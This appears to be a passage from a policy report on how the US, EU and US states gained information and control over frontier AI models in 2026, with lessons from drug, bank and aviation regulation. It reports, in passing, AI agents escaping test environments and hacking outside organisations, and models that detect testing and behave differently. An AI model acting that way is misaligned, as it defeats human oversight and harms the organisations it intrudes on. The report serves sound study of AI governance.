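Most of the frontier models Britain wanted to test came from American companies, which the US government could pressure far more than Britain could. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked developers to share new models voluntarily. Ten days later his Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone.

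A government too dependent on AI companies to stand up to them might well have signed the order, but it would probably not have imposed the ban. For the rest of the year, the administration mostly made requests that companies were formally free to decline.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Asked for up to 30 days with new models | Yes |
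| 12 June | Barred foreigners from two Anthropic models | No |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | On paper |
| July | Reportedly began deciding who got new models early | Yes, according to the White House |
| August | Completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities | Yes |
| 29 September | Signed a safety accord with six companies | Yes, with no penalty |
| Reported in December | Asked companies to pause cryptography research | It was a request |

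### What Executive Order 14409 asked for

The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. **Benchmarking.** Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
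3. **Access.** The developer lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". Officials have to protect the company's secrets.
4. **Selection.** The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer a week or nothing. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

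Officials could formally demand less under President Trump's order than under President Biden's 2023 order, which had compelled developers to report their test results. Trump's order called for companies to provide the models themselves, which Biden's had not, but made this voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warned that the process would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also thought that participants might face more probing questions about training data and test results.

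### How the industry changed the draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. That draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also attributes the cut in testing time from 90 days to 30 to lobbying. The cut was a real concession, because government testers had complained in 2024 that short tests supported only weak conclusions. With 90 days, they could have reported a flaw, waited for the developer to fix it and tested the model again.

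Otherwise, the industry got little. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" and thought the order was substantially the same as earlier drafts. The government would still set the standard and help choose the trusted partners. He said companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

The government's dependence on the companies explains part of this outcome. Officials still had no clear legal right to unreleased models, so they had to offer terms that developers would accept. But dependence doesn't explain why Trump cut the window at the last moment. Sacks objected to regulation in general. CGTN (2026) reported that he had written the week before the signing that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back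 in office. An administration with these views would probably have preferred a voluntary process even if it had needed nothing from the companies.

The companies did not get everything they had asked for. The order resembled the voluntary partnership that OpenAI had proposed in 2025, but it offered no relief from state laws or protection from liability.

### The ban on foreign users

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off all its customers rather than try to separate foreigners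 from Americans.

The government and an AI company disagreed about how serious a security flaw was. Officials worried that adversaries could exploit a jailbreak. Insurance Journal (2026) called the government's response the most significant official incursion into an AI company's operations ever.

The ban did not last long. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

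Officials imposed the ban even though they relied on Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA to use Mythos in cyber operations, according to Chatham House. That officials imposed the ban despite this help suggests that dependence had not made them timid.

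On the day of the partial release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and told them who the partners were. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. About two weeks later the administration gave the model a "green light", according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

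The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. RUSI points out that a company close to the national security agencies may win government contracts.

Sacks had helped weaken the May draft but could not prevent any of this. He wrote that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

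### Stopping a model without understanding it

Officials with a reason to worry and a legal instrument can stop a release without knowing what else the model can do, how its developer trained it or whether the flaw is easy to fix. The June ban gave them power over who used Fable 5 but none of this information. After a G7 meeting in France that month, the White House and Anthropic were working together on a framework for judging how severe a flaw in an AI model is. Even after stopping the model, the government wanted the company's help to decide how much the problem mattered.

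A power to stop releases can still help officials learn, because a company that fears a ban has a reason to show them more. But the company largely chooses what they see.

The bargaining example from earlier in the report, with its invented numbers, shows how much such a power might be worth. Early access gave the government a benefit of 10 and the company a loss of 2, and without any law the government had to concede 6 to get it. If officials could block a release, leaving the company at −5 without a deal, the concession would fall to (12 − 0 − 5) / 2 = 3.5.

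But blocking a model also hurts the government if it wants American AI to succeed. If that harm equals 4, the government's outside option falls to −4 and the concession rises to (12 + 4 − 5) / 2 = 5.5, almost as much as before. Forced access, which reduced the concession to nothing in the earlier example, gave the government something useful even without a deal, while a ban only lets it harm both sides.

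American interests suffered considerably in June. Trump had created a programme to sell American AI to allies, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to his administration, said the sudden removal of models from all foreign use showed that its strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the administration would need a more coherent and transparent policy if it wanted other countries to buy American AI. RUSI expected the ban to strengthen demand for home-grown models in Europe and for Chinese models in developing countries.

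So officials could rarely ban a model completely. Limiting it to certain users had fewer drawbacks, and they relied on this more in the following months.

### Choosing who could use new models

Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who got their most powerful cybersecurity models, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official responded that the White House did not approve companies' releases.

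In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) identified the government's scheme as Gold Eagle and reported that both companies needed official approval for their partner lists. The White House described participation as voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since a company might be free to stay out but unwilling to risk what happened to Anthropic in June.

The executive order had described the choice of partners as a joint decision, so the July reports suggest that the government had gained more say in that choice since signing it. Officials did not need to test a model to decide that a bank should get it before a foreign ministry, but they still needed the developer's help to find out whether the model was dangerous enough to justify a list.

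It was unclear how officials chose the partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership was perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". This demand gave the government another source of influence, because businesses that wanted early access now had to please officials as well as developers.

The testing part of the order moved more slowly and gave officials less control. The White House finished its framework for assessing models' hacking abilities by the August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that developers were invited to take part but not required to. The timing would have suited a tougher approach, since AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before. According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished more than a month later, so outsiders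 could not tell what access a developer was supposed to give or what happened if a model did badly.

### The accord of 29 September

By late September the government was in a strong position to demand more. It had shown that it could take a model off the market, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the public was worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

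Trump got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to sign a one-page voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

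Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord set out "four layers of controls and auditing" and referred vaguely to future laws, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

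On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a Semafor report. By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

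The auditors could learn a great deal about the companies, but they will work for the companies rather than the government. If their findings stay private, officials will depend on developers for information almost as much as before.

A weak bargaining position is a poor explanation for such a mild accord. The same administration had banned two models in June over one disputed flaw, so it could have threatened to do so again. Trump seems to have wanted less, and he said on the day of the signing that he would not "stifle" the technology. Money may have mattered too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. A donation can buy a hearing from any politician, even one with plenty of expert advisers, so such influence would not result from the government's dependence on companies for expertise or access.

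### The NSA and the cryptography research

The government's codebreaking experts were at least as good as the companies', but it still had to learn from the companies what their models could do. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration then asked them to pause the work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

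The NSA makes and breaks codes. According to VandeHei, it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous behaviour and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. Its expertise helped it act on what the companies said. It published a warning about encryption sooner than the companies had anticipated, then gave businesses specific guidance. But it could not have used its skill in cryptography to find out what an unreleased model had found inside a company's own systems.

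If a company expects officials to restrict any research it reports, it has a reason to report less, as McCarty's model of regulation would suggest. There is no sign that companies did so in the cryptography case, and they were pleased that the NSA had warned the public. But officials still depended on the companies' willingness to keep talking to them. A legal duty to report such discoveries would have reduced that dependence, although officials would still have had trouble noticing what a company left out.

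VandeHei also reports that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them, so it is hard to say whether the companies could have refused. If he is right, the government's position was much stronger than the voluntary wording of its order suggests, and the White House's July statement that it did not approve releases was misleading or soon out of date.

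### Did the government already have these powers in 2023?

Lutnick's letter justified the ban by citing "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That wording comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the law behind the ban was already five years old when the Biden administration negotiated its voluntary commitments. In its last days, in January 2025, that administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced models' weights, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply.

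But the same order would have been hard to issue in 2023, when chatbots could write poems and still made mistakes in arithmetic. Officials would have had to explain why foreigners should not use one, and a court or the president's own advisers might have been sceptical.

The hacking abilities of Mythos gave officials a much better reason to intervene in April 2026. According to PYMNTS, the administration left the industry alone through 2025 and early 2026, then abruptly changed course when powerful new models arrived. RUSI calls this "securitisation", meaning that once leaders treat an issue as an urgent threat, they can justify exceptional measures and leave the decisions to fewer people.

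The law therefore existed in 2023, but officials could not easily have used it until models looked like a security threat. They also became willing to read it broadly, and the ban covered even people who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights. The Center for American Progress says the administration took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. Commerce lifted the ban after 18 days, which left little time for a court to examine whether the administration had that authority.

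Ben Buchanan said in late 2024 that the government had very little control over what companies released. He was right about what it did in practice, but eighteen months later a different administration found that it could stop a release with a letter. The old law was less useful for learning about models, so the Biden administration would still have had to ask companies for access.

### Pressure without published rules

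Several critics accepted that the government might need to restrict a dangerous model but objected to how it was doing so. The Center for American Progress conceded that the government's actions against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it warned that if officials can decide in secret who gets a powerful model, they could give it to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or demand changes to what a model says about politics. The Center did not claim that any of these abuses had happened.

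On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the August framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that officials may need to keep some parts secret, but argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies could favour them over smaller and open-source developers and help them capture their regulator. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, the free-market group that had objected to Biden's reporting duty in 2023.

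Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules about who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal. The lack of such rules also makes it harder to challenge the government. A company has much less to sue over when it agrees to a request than when it receives an order.

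RUSI applies the idea of capture to the government's influence over AI companies, rather than their influence over it. Because there is no common standard for access, each developer has to negotiate individually with Washington, and a company that the government has just labelled a risk can hardly refuse. A published standard would give companies something to cite when resisting this pressure, though it would not remove it.

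Unpublished rules also hurt the government, because companies may share less with officials if they can't predict what will happen to the information or whether a promise will still hold a few months later. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the informal system with a power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

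## Do legal powers to demand information work better than goodwill?

In June 2026 the US government could stop a model's release, but it still had to ask developers to give its testers access. European Union (EU) law already included a right of access, and since August 2026 EU officials have been able to demand documents from a frontier developer, test its models and fine it for refusing. They spent the first four months mostly sending written questions, and they negotiated access to the model they most wanted, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

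### What the AI Act lets officials demand

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but officials could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change that date. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing the duties for these models on schedule, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

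The office can escalate in three steps:

1. **Documents.** Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can ask for the technical records that developers have to keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are obeying the law.
2. **Evaluation.** Under *Article 92*, the office can test a model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm.
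3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine for breaching President Biden's reporting duty was $10,000.

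*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets European Commission officials ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can make the developer switch off logging that would show what they were testing. If they find an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, they can keep a model off the market before they open a formal case. As written, these powers go well beyond any access that the British or American government has described.

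The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, leaves a large gap because it excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the office has no right to examine a model before release, when AISI does some of its most useful work.

### Four months of enforcement

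The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, had found the office's approach "very cooperative" until then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the office wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model's use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

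That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. Both developers gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

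This is the best evidence so far that a legal power to demand information achieves more than goodwill alone. If AISI had found a company's voluntary answers inadequate, it could only have asked again.

It is less clear that the compulsory answers were better. In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine or a compulsory evaluation of any model.

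The research exemption may also limit this case. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption means the Act doesn't cover testing, and the office wants to know how the two companies contain and test their models. If the lawyers are right, the companies could refuse to answer some of the office's most important questions.

Enforcement is slow even without such disputes. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission has to send a second before it can impose a fine, Euractiv reported. A Commission spokesman said in September that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but by December they were still several steps away from doing so. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of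 powers.

The EU still relies partly on goodwill. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while companies that don't sign, the best known being Meta, can expect more questions. Officials can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding information. These are the small favours that Coglianese and colleagues described in other industries, but under the Act a company that turns them down must still answer demands for information.

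### Why Britain got Mythos first

In April 2026 Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview with Anthropic's consent and no legal power to demand access, while European regulators did not get access. This does not show that goodwill works better than law, because the EU's powers to demand access were still four months from taking effect.

AISI also had a better team. It had more than 100 technical staff and had already built the simulated cyberattacks it needed. The AI Office had more than 140 staff, but only about 40 worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, as Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Anthropic had more to gain from AISI's tests. It may also have preferred a tester that could not fine it for what it found, though there is no direct evidence of this.

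The April episode shows that skilled testers can get a model without a law, and that a law not yet in force does not guarantee access. It can't show whether Britain would have done better or worse with its own law, and it is weak evidence about companies that refuse, because Anthropic had agreed.

The EU later got access to the successor model, Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

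ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect, but the law may not be the reason, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to a Mythos model before then. The American ban on foreign users in June, which the Commission said should not be discriminatory (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)), can explain only 18 days of the wait. American officials' influence over who got new models may explain more.

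The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes access that Brussels had negotiated, and there is no sign that the Commission ordered it under Article 92. The coming power may still have helped, because Virkkunen had pointed out before August that access would become mandatory where necessary. Anthropic therefore knew that the EU's alternative to a deal was improving. In the bargaining example, a similar change reduced what the government had to concede even though it never used its power. The public record doesn't show how much this mattered to Anthropic.

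ENISA still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1 in early September, which suggests a limit to the EU's power. A law that applies to models on the European market gives officials little authority over a model that the developer offers only to American partners.

### Does the AI Office know what to ask?

Christoph considered the AI Office badly under-resourced for its task, and cited a recommendation by the research group Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who can alert it to dangerous models and help evaluate them. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting in October on models that had escaped their developers' control.

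Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission has to consider whether the expert had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which signed an agreement in November to assess OpenAI's models. The rule does not automatically exclude someone in his position. But the people who know a company's models best often learned about them by working with the company, so the Commission may have to choose between expertise and independence.

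*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access will not be enough, even with more staff, because developers still decide what counts as safe, what counts as a good test and when to stop testing. One example comes from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for a similar model.

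She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and to have each company explain its decisions under the same headings. Officials could then compare companies and see which ones are unusual, though not whose choices are right. The list would also help with an old problem, which is that a regulator has to know that information exists before it can demand it. Article 91 is already broad enough for the office to ask many of these questions.

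### What California and New York require

California and New York passed disclosure laws without ever testing an unreleased model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold used in Biden's executive order. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
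|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

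Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, which outside testers can hardly study. New York's law, after amendments that brought it closer to California's, has similar requirements for published safety plans.

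Neither law entitles officials to test a model or inspect its weights. Both depend on the company's own account, so a developer that never looked for a danger could truthfully report finding none. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a rule California adopted without needing any expertise in testing. The rule closes a gap that Anthropic had pointed out to Governor Newsom in 2024.

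California's legislators had expert advice. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier models. In June 2025 the group, working mostly from public evidence and the history of other industries, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Legislators also had the safety plans that leading developers had begun to publish under voluntary commitments such as those made in Seoul, and SB 53 made publishing such plans compulsory. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

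Goodwill therefore contributed to the law, but through public documents rather than privileged access. The states are good evidence that a government can pass disclosure laws before it has a testing institute, but much weaker evidence on whether it could write sound rules about which models are safe to release.

### Medicines: the applicant has to prove its case

Older regulators have had decades to learn which ways of getting information work. In 1937 an American company dissolved a medicine in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it.

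The power of this arrangement became clear in 1960, when the FDA gave an application for thalidomide to a newly hired reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She thought the company's evidence was incomplete, though she did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects. Each time she asked for more evidence, the company had to wait. It withdrew the application after doctors abroad had linked the drug to thousands of injured babies. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval.

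A regulator in Kelsey's position can protect the public without knowing as much as the company. Unanswered questions delay the sale, so the company has a strong reason to answer them. Companies developing frontier models usually have less reason to answer, because they can release a model while officials still have questions about it.

The FDA had some expertise before it had this power, because government chemists had studied food and drugs since the nineteenth century. But it did not have enough to do everything Congress asked. It had to enlist the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether the thousands of drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 worked.

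An AI law could easily put the burden of proof on developers, but it would be harder to say what they had to prove. A clinical trial measures what a drug does to patients, but no test of a frontier model comes close to predicting how it will behave with millions of users. Drug reviews also commonly take most of a year, during which an AI company might release several models. And a model can do damage before release, while its developer is using it internally, whereas an unapproved drug in a warehouse harms nobody.

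The FDA's record with AI is encouraging but narrow. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology, and none used generative AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the accountability of this system as strong because the FDA reviews devices before sale, advisory committees and Congress provide scrutiny, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. Its reviewers can still assess how most of these devices perform. Rost argues that disclosure helps much less with frontier models, some of which detect that they are being tested and behave differently. He made the ratings alone, compared only six cases, and presents his conclusions as hypotheses.

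### Banking: examiners have a right of entry

Bank examiners can inspect a bank without waiting for it to apply for anything. In the 1860s Congress gave federal examiners the right to look into all of a national bank's affairs and to question its staff under oath. Today teams of examiners work with the largest American banks all year. The examiners' reports are confidential, which helps banks speak frankly to them but makes it harder for the public to judge the examiners' work.

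Bank examiners had legal power well before they had expertise. The early examiners were few, and for decades they earned a fee for each examination, which rewarded speed over care. Supervisors became more skilled partly by examining banks, which they could do because the banks had to let them in.

A legal right to inspect a company does not make officials act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had let it take too long to fix the ones they found. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its staff too deferential to the banks.

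Of the three methods, this one would probably help most with what AI testers can't see, such as a developer's monitoring, incident records and use of unreleased models. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The Commission's right to ask for the same access that employees have could give such teams a legal basis, at least for models on the market. METR's team at Anthropic does similar work, but only because Anthropic invited it.

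Two features of banking would be hard to copy for AI. A bank needs a charter and usually deposit insurance, so its regulators can threaten to shut it down, while an American AI developer needs no licence. Banks also keep their accounts in a standard form, so an examiner can compare one with hundreds of others. An AI inspector would have little to compare, because there are only a few frontier developers and each describes its risks in its own way. Governments could staff a small inspectorate quickly, but its members might see the companies they inspect as their most likely future employers.

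### Aviation: when the manufacturer does the checking

Aviation is the closest case to a government building expertise before it had legal powers. The US government set up an aeronautics research body in 1915, eleven years before Congress gave officials the power to certify aircraft. Manufacturers wanted certification too, because passengers were afraid to fly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. But it has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated most of this work to Boeing.

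The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far each time it activated. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the change, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

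In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. An investigation by the House transportation committee had also blamed the FAA for poor oversight. The agency had the legal power to demand the information and the technical background to understand it, but it lacked an up-to-date account of the design. It had also handed much of the checking to employees of Boeing, which wanted the aircraft in service quickly.

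AI oversight already relies heavily on this kind of delegation. The open letter to EU leaders complained that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for enough capacity to verify them. The American state laws have the same weakness. The auditors under the White House accord will be in much the same position as Boeing's certification staff.

Models also change after officials have seen them, as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. After the MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. These systems include software that moves an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. A similar duty for AI developers would be fairly easy to write, but enforcing it would take officials who understood the models well enough to notice an unreported change.
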